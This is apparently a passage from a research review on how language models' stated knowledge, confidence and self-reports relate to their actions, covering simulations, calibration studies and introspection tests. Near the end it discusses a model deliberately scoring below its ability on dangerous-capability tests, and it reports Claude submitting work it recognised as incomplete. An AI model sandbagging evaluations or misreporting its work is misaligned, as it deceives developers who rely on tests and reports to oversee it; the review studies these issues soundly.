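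### Noticing a problem and responding to it

The bandit rule specifies which button to press. Most decisions have no such rule, and a bad outcome could mean either that the agent misread the situation or that it read the situation correctly and responded badly. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) designed a simulation to distinguish these two failures.

The agent manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, including port congestion, demand and a supplier's health, change regardless of what the agent does. The agent sees only noisy signs of them, such as how long ships wait for a berth. Each week it must place an order and write down its reasons, and another model checks whether those reasons name the problems actually present.

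Deb and Krishnan compare the agent's costs with those of two programs. One tops up the stock to a fixed level and ignores every sign of trouble. The other is an ideal reasoner that receives the same weekly information as the agent. It calculates the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes whichever action is cheapest on average. The agent's skill score is

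(cost of the simple rule − cost of the agent) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the ideal reasoner).

In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the ideal reasoner cost $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 cost $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Claude Sonnet 5 saved $562 and the ideal reasoner saved $2,169, so Claude Sonnet 5 scored 562/2,169, or 0.26. An agent that scores below zero would have spent less by ignoring the signs. Each model played 50 such runs.

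| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average skill score | Correctly diagnosed problem weeks in which stock ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

The models were about equally good at noticing problems, usually in the week they began, but they differed greatly in how well they responded. Some responses were too weak and others too strong. Claude correctly diagnosed a congested port but then stopped ordering by sea, because it counted 104 units stuck in transit as stock it could rely on, and it was out of stock for the last four weeks. DeepSeek overreacted to a two-week canal closure by locking in freight rates for four weeks, flying in goods and ordering 80 more units, although it sold about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way.

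The last column of the table is a poor measure of the gap, as Deb and Krishnan acknowledge. An agent can keep its shelves full by overspending, and an empty shelf may result from an order placed weeks earlier. All four models also ran out of stock more often in the problem weeks they diagnosed than in those they missed (34 percent versus 19 percent for Claude), probably because the worst weeks are the easiest to notice.

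The skill score is better, but it also has weaknesses. The ideal reasoner knows the simulation's true probabilities, while the models get only a description in words. The share of problems named does not account for false alarms, so an agent that named every possible problem every week would get a perfect score.

A model can name a problem without knowing what to do about it. Claude wrote that further orders would only add to an oversized pipeline and acted accordingly, but its plan was bad. The simulation separates misreading the situation from responding badly to it, but many of the bad responses may occur because the model hasn't worked out the right one.

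### Knowing when to use a tool

An agent with tools, such as a search engine or a weather service, has to decide whether it needs them. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested this decision in 18 models with 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required tools, some could be done without any, and the rest mixed the two. In one condition, the model had to list the tools it would need without carrying out the task. In the other, it worked freely, and the researchers recorded which tools it used.

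Each task then falls into one of four combinations, since the model can be right or wrong in its judgement and right or wrong in its action. The gap is the share of tasks where only the judgement was right minus the share where only the action was right. These are the results for Qwen3-235B, in percent:

| Task and version | Both right | Only judgement right | Only action right | Both wrong | Gap |
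|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools required, no reasoning | 53.2 | 43.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | +42.6 |
| Tools required, reasoning | 92.2 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | +2.0 |
| No tools required, no reasoning | 6.3 | 1.8 | 38.9 | 53.0 | −37.2 |
| No tools required, reasoning | 4.8 | 19.9 | 13.6 | 61.8 | +6.3 |

When the task required tools, the version without reasoning nearly always listed the right ones but often failed to use them. The reasoning version almost eliminated this failure. On tasks that required no tools, the version without reasoning often listed a tool as necessary, then did the task without it. This may be partly because asking for a list of necessary tools suggests that there are some.

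A model can have a small gap and still perform badly. On the tasks without tools, reasoning brought the gap much closer to zero, but the model got both the judgement and the action right slightly less often. On the mixed tasks, GPT-4o had a gap of exactly zero because the two kinds of mismatch were equally common, but it got both the judgement and the action wrong on 89 percent of the tasks.

Reasoning also did not help every model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a gap of 44.5 points on tasks that required tools. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged that it needed no tool but used one anyway in 42 percent of the tasks that required none. This tool use was wasteful, but Li and colleagues found that the model still completed 96 percent of those tasks correctly.

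### Beliefs, statements and moves

A model may also have useful information that it neither states nor acts on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looked for this in three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in each of several rounds. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from earlier rounds.

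The researchers estimated the model's belief about this probability by asking the model and by training a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the probability from the network's internal activity just before it chooses. In four of five tests across their games, the beliefs decoded by the probe were more accurate than those the model stated.

They then worked out the best reply to each belief. Suppose A earns the model 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while B earns it 3 and 7 respectively. If the model believes the opponent will play A 30 percent of the time, A is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2 points on average and B is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 7 = 5.8, so the model should play B.

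In about 95 percent of games, the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. That share exaggerates the problem, because a model that gives the worse move even a small probability earns slightly less than one that never plays it. The size of the loss is a better measure. Llama covered only 34 percent of the distance between random and perfect play, and the best reply to its decoded belief would have closed 96 percent of the remaining gap. Replies based on its stated beliefs would also have done better than its own moves.

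It is less clear that the decoded quantity is a belief in any strong sense. Sobotka and colleagues checked whether a formula of the same kind could predict each quantity from the game history alone. For most quantities it could not, but for the opponent's probability of playing A it did almost as well as the probe, because a rough count of the opponent's past moves is enough to estimate that probability. The experiment therefore shows that Llama failed to use information it had been given, whether or not it had formed a belief from that information. The prompt also allowed only a one-letter reply, so the model had to compare the two averages without writing anything down.

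Part of the loss came from a bias towards the letter A. When A was the best reply to the decoded belief, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, they gave B a much lower and more variable probability. Swapping the labels showed that the models favoured the letter A regardless of which option the prompt listed first. In GPT-5.4 mini, a more recent model, the gap largely closed in games with two possible moves but reopened in games with three.

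### Why the right conclusion can fail to produce the right action

The letter bias is a habit, probably from training, and habits explain several of these failures. When Schmied and colleagues repeated one button many times in the history, the smallest Gemma2 model chose that button up to 96 percent of the time, even if it had given low rewards. They attribute this to training on text prediction. The largest version chose the repeated button only 14 percent of the time but remained greedy, so a model can overcome one habit and still have others.

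Models are also bad at acting randomly on request, but that explains little of their failure to act on their stated conclusions in these tasks. The upper-confidence-bound rule either selects one button or leaves a tie between untried buttons, in which case the model can press any of them. Against an opponent with fixed odds, a player can always choose a best move without randomizing. The difficulty would matter more in poker, where an opponent can exploit a player who never varies their play.

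Another possibility is that the network contains the relevant belief but uses it poorly. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by adding a signal to the network's internal activity to push it towards a particular belief about the opponent. In the simple game, this moved the model's choices in the expected direction in around 70 percent of trials, against 50 percent by chance. For gpt-oss in a version of poker, it did no better than chance. Either the belief has little influence on the choice, or the probe found only part of what the network uses. Deb and Krishnan cite a study of tool use by Cheng and colleagues with a similar result. Both the judgement that a tool is necessary and the decision to use it could be read from the network, but the two diverged in its later layers.

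Giving the model its decoded belief in words had a much stronger effect on its choices and reduced the letter bias, but it did not reliably raise the payoff. A model that receives the right estimate still has to work out the best reply.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) provides evidence that a model's written reasoning influences its choice, rather than merely commenting on a choice made in some other way. The paper studied agents moving around simple grid worlds described in text. When the researchers inserted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another and forced the model to act at once, its action matched the inserted reasoning. Changing the network's internal activity during the reasoning gave them much less control over the action.

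This fits the two examples above, in which Gemma pressed the button it had just named and Claude followed the plan it had just written. When a model reasons before acting, the text seems to guide the action, which is hard to reconcile with a complete separation between describing and executing. The failure often comes earlier, when the model has written down correct facts but draws the wrong conclusion from them. Whether a researcher records this as a gap between knowing and doing or as a mistake in reasoning depends on whether they count the facts as knowledge or only the conclusion.

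### Inability and reluctance

Some models name the right action but don't choose it. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment, drawn from clinical guidelines and published cases. Depending on the model, 3.1 to 9.1 percent of responses mentioned the correct next step in the reasoning but left it out of the final decision.

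This happened most in the more cautious models, such as Qwen 3.6-Plus (9.1 percent) and GLM-5 (8.4 percent). Typically, the guidelines allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed the right one but then asked for more information. In other cases, it identified the test result that should determine the treatment but still offered several.

Zhang and colleagues call these failures of decision rather than of knowledge. Some of them probably are, since training can make a model hold back from a choice it could make correctly. But the scoring program only checked whether the reasoning mentioned the right step. A model that lists three treatments, one of them right, may not know which to prefer, in which case it is sensible to ask for more information. To tell reluctance from inability, a researcher could require the model to choose one of the options it had listed. The model was holding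 back if it usually chose correctly, and didn't know which option was right if it did no better than chance.

Making a model more decisive doesn't give it that knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap between what it said and what it did, 3.1 percent, but it also had the lowest score on the guideline questions, 15.8 percent. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 23.0 percent. Between the two versions, the number of times the model stopped to ask for more evidence fell from 155 to 4, while the number of times it acted when it should have stopped rose from 56 to 158. On this measure, a model can narrow the gap by committing to an answer more often, even if the answer is wrong.

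## Predicting which tasks the model will get right

A model benefits from committing to an answer more often only if it can predict which of its answers will probably be right. Such a prediction is also a description, but of the model's ability rather than of a rule or a procedure, so researchers can compare it with what the model then does.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate. A well-calibrated model succeeds on 90 percent of the tasks it gives 90 percent confidence. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks the model will get right than to tasks it will get wrong. An invented example with ten tasks shows how a model can have one without the other. The model states its confidence in each task and makes a first attempt. A researcher then has it repeat each task 100 times.

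| Task | Stated confidence | Success rate over 100 attempts | First attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 80% | Right |
| B | 96% | 70% | Right |
| C | 94% | 60% | Right |
| D | 92% | 50% | Wrong |
| E | 90% | 40% | Right |
| F | 88% | 30% | Wrong |
| G | 86% | 20% | Wrong |
| H | 84% | 15% | Wrong |
| I | 82% | 10% | Wrong |
| J | 80% | 5% | Wrong |

The model ranks the tasks in exactly the right order, but it is overconfident on every one. Its average confidence is 89 percent, while only 40 percent of its first attempts are right.

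The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. The first attempts include four successes and six failures, which make 24 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in 23 of them, so the AUROC is 0.96.

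A model that stated 40 percent for every task would be calibrated on these first attempts, but its AUROC would be 0.5. It would also have a better (lower) Brier score than the model in the table, 0.24 against 0.44. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The model in the table is still more useful to someone who keeps records. They could correct for its poor calibration by learning to trust it only when its confidence is above 93 percent, whereas a constant estimate would give them no way to rank the tasks by how likely the model is to succeed.

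Papers use the terms differently. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for example, uses "calibration" for the ranking, so a report that models are well calibrated can have either meaning.

Researchers can ask a model for an estimate before or after an attempt. Only the earlier estimate can prevent a serious failure, but it has to be based on the task alone. Afterwards the model can also examine its answer, as GPT-4o did when it recognised that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. The later estimate is not always better. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) reports that one model's AUROC rose from 0.76 before answering to 0.87 afterwards, while another's fell from 0.81 to 0.77.

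### Two early studies

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced two measures of a model's estimate that it is right. They worked at Anthropic, mostly with base models of up to 52 billion parameters. For P(True), the model answers a question, and the researchers then show it the question and its answer and record the probability it assigns to "True". P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate that it will answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer.

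Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 percent. With 20 examples in the prompt, the largest model's estimates were reasonably well calibrated, and the answers it rated above 50 percent were right much more often than its answers overall. The model also judged answers to short questions better when it could see several of its other attempts.

P(IK) required training. The researchers had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict the share of correct answers through an extra output. On new trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.86. Without further training, the AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on writing Python functions, and the model was mostly underconfident on new kinds of task. Its estimates responded sensibly to new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model estimated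 an 18 percent chance of answering correctly. The estimate rose to 78 percent when the prompt included an article about the one in Idaho.

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to write its confidence beside its answers to arithmetic questions. They kept the answers fixed and labelled each question with the percentage of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right.

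The training questions mostly involved addition and subtraction, and GPT-3's median accuracy on them was 21 percent. The researchers then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, where its median accuracy was 65 percent. Its Brier score on these questions was 0.22, better than the 0.34 for a constant estimate chosen from the training data. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant. A simple formula based on features such as the number of digits did worse than GPT-3 on both sets, though only slightly on the questions with several answers. GPT-3 had thus learned something about its own accuracy that carried over to some new questions.

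Jang and colleagues list findings of this kind among their examples of models that know more than they can do. But neither study shows that a model knows an answer it cannot produce. The correct P(IK) for a question is the share of the model's answers that are right, so it is zero for a question the model never gets right. An accurate low estimate shows that the model can predict its failure, which it can do without knowing the answer. P(True) comes closer to showing such knowledge, because a model may recognise a good answer that it rarely gives, but in these tests it had given the answer at least once. GPT-3's confidence was about a type of question, like that of a student who says they usually get long division wrong.

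A high P(IK) does not prove knowledge either. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for any composite number (a whole number with divisors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. There are 74 of them, so a model that picked numbers in that range at random would be right about three quarters of the time.

The estimates may also mostly reflect how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models with different training data on trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's average P(IK) was about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it could answer itself. This small difference leaves open whether the estimates rest on privileged access, which is knowledge of the model's own states that an outside observer would lack.

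### Predictions before coding tasks

Both early studies mostly tested models on short-answer questions, where a wrong prediction does little harm. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python tasks and asked them to estimate their probability of solving each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The researchers turned reasoning off so that models could not solve a task in hidden text before giving an estimate.

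Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Stronger Claude models were steadily less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The Claude models also appeared to be getting better at ranking tasks, although most still did it less well than several Llama and GPT models.

### Contracts with a penalty for failure

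In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1, and the model could decline. Its earlier decisions and any results stayed in the prompt. The models could solve half the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while a model that predicted its success perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

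If a model estimates its chance of success as p, its expected profit from accepting is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1 dollars.

A model that maximizes average profit should therefore accept whenever p is above 50 percent. If it estimates its chance at 80 percent, it calculates an expected profit of 60 cents. If the real chance is 50 percent, it makes nothing on average, even though accepting was reasonable given its estimate.

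The models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. At each level of accumulated profit, the researchers found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted from declined contracts, and these thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

They also calculated how much each model appeared to value money, using the fact that a model at its threshold t should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value of having w dollars, then

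t · u(w + 1) + (1 − t) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

The resulting values always rose with profit, as they should for a rational agent. But this is not a real test, because rearranging the equation gives

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − t) / t) · (u(w) − u(w − 1)),

so every extra dollar must have a positive value as long as t lies between 0 and 1. What the calculation does measure is caution. At a threshold of 70 percent, for instance, the next dollar is worth only 43 percent as much as the last one. All the models were cautious in this sense.

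The model's decisions were still consistent with its estimates, although the estimates were wrong. It wrote its estimate just before its decision in the same reply, so the number could guide the choice, much as written reasoning guides an agent's next move. In the bandit and stock-management tasks, by contrast, models often described a situation correctly and then responded badly.

Experience helped some models. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, close to the ideal rate, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and still earned about nothing. The successful models gained mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since their ranking of the tasks improved only slightly. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, even though the prompt included instructions to learn from earlier failures.

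### Estimates during long tasks

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models predict their success more accurately as they learn more about a task. Ten models tried to fix problems in real software projects, with up to 70 tool calls for each of 499 tasks. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. For six of the ten models, discrimination was not significantly better after the task than after the first call. The Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they would solve, which at first improved their discrimination. Their confidence on tasks they would fail rose more slowly and later undid this gain. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others, so the exclusion of reasoning from the first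 two experiments probably doesn't explain the overconfidence there.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a similar problem in newer models on 100 harder software tasks. For each task, one copy of a model wrote a solution and another copy estimated whether the solution would succeed. The second copy could inspect the project but not run the tests.

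| Model (Kaddour and colleagues) | Tasks solved | Average confidence after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished solution seemed to make the ranking slightly worse, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the second copy gave a task a 45 percent chance of success because the correct name of a browser setting would be hard to find. It raised its estimate to 82 percent after seeing a plausible solution, but the solution failed. Gemini's estimates before the attempt averaged 99 percent, so they were of little use for ranking the tasks.

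Claude's confidence usually fell as it worked. Its average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at the three-quarter mark, below its real success rate. But the estimate fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones, so the drop was almost useless as a warning. If models have sound knowledge and fail only in execution, they should recognise many of their own errors, but they could barely do so on these tasks.

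Asking the second copy to look for bugs made its estimates less overconfident. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell almost equally on good and bad solutions, so rescaling its original estimates worked better. Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell more on solutions that failed, which suggests better judgement, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### Whether stronger models predict better

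Larger models often make better predictions, but part of their apparent advantage comes from succeeding more often. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, with two models of 9 billion parameters on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Each model estimated its chance of success before each task. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2's predictions were 13 percentage points too high on average, compared with 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B.

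GLM-5.2, the large model, predicted a success rate of 86 percent and achieved about 73 percent. The two small models predicted 77 and 80 percent but achieved only about 55 and 42 percent. They overestimated by more than GLM-5.2 did, though GLM-5.2 also had less room to overestimate because no prediction can exceed 100 percent. GLM-5.2's Brier score of 0.21 was better than the small models' 0.30 and 0.40, but it would have scored slightly better, about 0.20, by predicting its real success rate for every task.

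On a task that involved setting up a login system, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88 percent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81 percent, and Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. Qwen3.5-9B's prediction was more accurate on another task, where it predicted an 18 percent chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

Other tests do not show prediction improving steadily with capability. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano, at 0.87, did better than GPT-5-nano, at 0.64. The paper gives no AUROC for GPT-5.5, probably because the model made too few mistakes to measure how well it predicts them.

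*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a choice between solving a question and delegating it. Every model, including those in the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families, chose to solve more questions than it got right, and some almost never delegated.

The newest results are for judgements that models make after finishing a task. *AgentTime* (2026) compared models' ratings of programs they had written with the programs' scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated their programs about 20 percentage points too high on average, and their ratings had little correlation with the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its programs' scores, sometimes giving more than 90 percent to a program that scored below 50.

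Claude Opus 5, by contrast, usually rated its work more than 10 points too low, which changes the direction of the error but doesn't necessarily make the ratings more accurate. On one very hard project, both it and GPT-5.6 Sol correctly reported that the work had gone badly, but they estimated scores of around 70 percent when the real scores were 7 and 14.5 percent.

### Training models to predict their own success

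One way to improve these estimates is to reward them for matching the outcome. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on household tasks in a text-based game. At each step, the model chose an action and stated its confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward for the confidence was

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 20 percent, stating 20 percent earns 0.84 on average, while stating 90 percent earns only 0.35.

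Training reduced the average gap between confidence and success rate from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward version. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only about 6 percent of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the model's average confidence fell from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent. Stating 6 percent every time would have nearly eliminated the gap without distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones.

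Discrimination improved more modestly. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, while training the model only to state its confidence in the right format gave 0.71. The model became better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. In a second game, it showed some ability to predict the success of an attempt early on. The training did not make the model better at the household tasks themselves, where its success rate stayed at around 20 percent.

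Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained models to fall back on a safe option, such as answering "I don't know", when they are unsure of succeeding. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else, so even a wild guess has a higher expected reward than the safe option. The researchers added a smaller reward, c, for choosing the safe option, so that attempting a task has the higher expected reward only when the chance of success is greater than c.

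In practice, models trained this way could learn to give up on everything. Once they almost never tried, they had too few successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore maximized

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log P(no error),

where "no error" covers both success and falling back. The logarithm makes the pressure to succeed stronger as success becomes rarer. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 percent of problems, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. At most 20.9 percent of the answers can have been correct before, so the models must have abstained on nearly three quarters of the problems or more.

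This is good evidence that training can teach a model to recognise likely failures. It doesn't show that the model could have predicted them from the question alone, because it abstained only after working on the problem.

### Taking a model at its word

A model's claim that it can do a task is weak evidence that it can. Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both gave estimates of 88 percent, and the difference was visible only in their records. Anyone relying on such an estimate needs to know how often that model has succeeded at similar tasks when it stated a similar confidence. But that record may not apply to other kinds of task, as Kadavath and colleagues found when they moved from trivia to code.

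A model's claim that it cannot do something is also unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal when asked directly, but claimed not to know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, the same model said it did not know when asked directly, but gave a detailed false answer when the question began with that phrase. Relying on its responses to the "Do you know the answer?" versions would underestimate its knowledge on the first question and overestimate it on the second.

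Sometimes a model rightly doubts that it can do a task but doesn't act on the doubt. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents ask for help, found that Claude often recognised that it could not complete a task and submitted its work anyway. This is a gap between what the model can describe about its own ability and what it does, and better estimates of that ability would not close it on their own.

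The accuracy of self-prediction also matters when developers test for dangerous abilities, because a model might deliberately score below its true level. Barkan and colleagues point out that an overconfident model would tend to miss its target score. Suppose a model wants to score 50 percent on a test and believes it can solve 90 percent of the questions, but can solve only 60 percent. It would try to solve five ninths of the questions and fail the rest on purpose. If it chose them at random, it would score only about 33 percent. Barkan and colleagues think such a shortfall would probably be noticeable in the models they tested, but training that improves self-prediction would make it easier for a model to hit its target.

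## Whether self-reports draw on the model's own internal knowledge

When a model states its confidence in a task, or explains how it added 36 and 59, it is describing itself. It might base the description on the internal states that drive its behaviour, or on general knowledge, such as how hard people find that kind of task or how schools teach addition. A description based on general knowledge can happen to be true, but it would stay the same if the model worked differently. The description and the behaviour could then disagree without either being a slip, because the two were never connected.

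### Privileged access

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, most philosophers accept that people have privileged access to their own mental states. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) give the example of hunger in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. A person can tell she is hungry without observing her own behaviour, while others have to go by her expression or what she says. They define a language model as having strict privileged access to a fact if it can report the fact because its internal states encode it, and an observer who sees only the model's input and output text cannot reliably infer the fact.

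To test whether a model's self-reports draw on its own internal knowledge, researchers give an outside observer the same public evidence and check whether the model still does better. Aoki and colleagues describe a case that fails this test. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature setting. Song, Lederman and colleagues found that the model was inferring the temperature from the style of the sentence. Whatever the setting, it generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as well.

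If the observer is weak or very different from the model, the model may outperform it for reasons unrelated to privileged access.

### Reports about grammar

Grammar offers a good check on self-reports because researchers can measure a model's preference between two sentences directly, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. They can also use a metalinguistic prompt, which asks the model a question about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate the difference with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

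Hu and Levy tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, comparing the models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities they assigned to text. Measuring probabilities directly generally gave similar or better results than prompting, and the two methods agreed less as the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. A model that misjudges a sentence when asked may therefore still have learned the grammatical rule involved. Hu and Levy suggest that this could support a distinction between competence and performance in models, with the probabilities representing competence.

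Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, turned the comparison into a test of privileged access. They used 21 open models from four families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and 1,048 pairs of sentences that differ in grammaticality. Each model got two scores for each pair. The Direct score compares the probabilities of the sentences themselves:

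Direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

The Meta score is the same kind of difference, but between the model's possible answers to a question about the sentences, such as which is better English. If a model gives "Every child has studied" 20 times the probability of "Every child have studied", its Direct score is about 3.0. If, when asked, it is only four times as likely to pick the correct sentence as the wrong one, its Meta score is about 1.4.

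Every model did better than chance by both methods, but the methods often disagreed about particular pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. For example, if each method were right on 80 out of 100 pairs, they would agree on 68 by chance and on 76 with a kappa of 0.25.

Low agreement doesn't rule out privileged access, because a model's answers might still match its own probabilities better than they match any other model's. Song and colleagues therefore compared each model's Meta scores with the Direct scores of all 21 models. Some of these models were nearly identical, such as versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Similar models should predict one another fairly well anyway, so a model's Meta scores would be evidence of privileged access if they matched its own Direct scores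 more closely than similarity alone can explain.

The researchers found no evidence that models have privileged access to their own probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than a near-copy's. After the researchers allowed for similarity between models, models matched themselves slightly less well than expected. A near-copy is a demanding comparison, since it leaves little for privileged access to add. But even within one model, the correlation between its answers and its probabilities never exceeded 0.25 on the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, so the answers carried little information about the probabilities. The result was the same when the models had to choose between two possible next words, even in random strings of words with no right answer.

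Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters tended to assign higher probabilities to correct sentences more reliably than they could identify those sentences when asked, while larger models were better at identifying them. Song and colleagues suspect that larger models understand the questions better. They also acknowledge that finding no evidence of introspection in open models doesn't rule it out in larger commercial ones.

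### Predicting behaviour and describing habits

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, did find a self-advantage in predicting behaviour. They asked models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of the word it would use to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Models had to answer without a chain of thought.

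Before fine-tuning, models did about as well as always guessing the most common response would. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on examples of its own behaviour, fine-tuned a different model on the same examples, and tested both on new sets of questions.

| Model whose behaviour was predicted (Binder and colleagues) | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
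| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

A difference in general ability could explain one of these rows but not both. More data wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama barely improved after 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, however, the advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time, although it had no training in predicting the new behaviour. General knowledge about language models would not have produced this shift.

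The predictions also carried information about probabilities. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. It should then predict "a" as the second character with a probability of 70 percent. On such a task, training Llama to predict itself cut the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, compared with 21.3 after training on another model's behaviour. This training brought the model's predictions closer to its behaviour, whereas the sampling experiments required models to fit their behaviour to a stated distribution. It can therefore narrow the gap between prediction and behaviour without improving the behaviour.

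Song and colleagues object that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were. GPT-4o differs from Llama in many ways, and a near-copy of Llama might have predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama itself did. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates its own response internally and then works out the property it was asked about. If so, a near-copy could predict Llama by simulating itself, but an observer with only the training examples could not. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write.

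Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in a particular way, such as writing insecure code or making risky choices, and then asked the models about themselves. The models could describe the behavior, for instance by saying that their code is insecure. As another explanation, Song and colleagues suggest that ordinary training text may already link unsafe code with statements about producing dangerous code, so fine-tuning on unsafe code could make those statements more likely without any self-examination.

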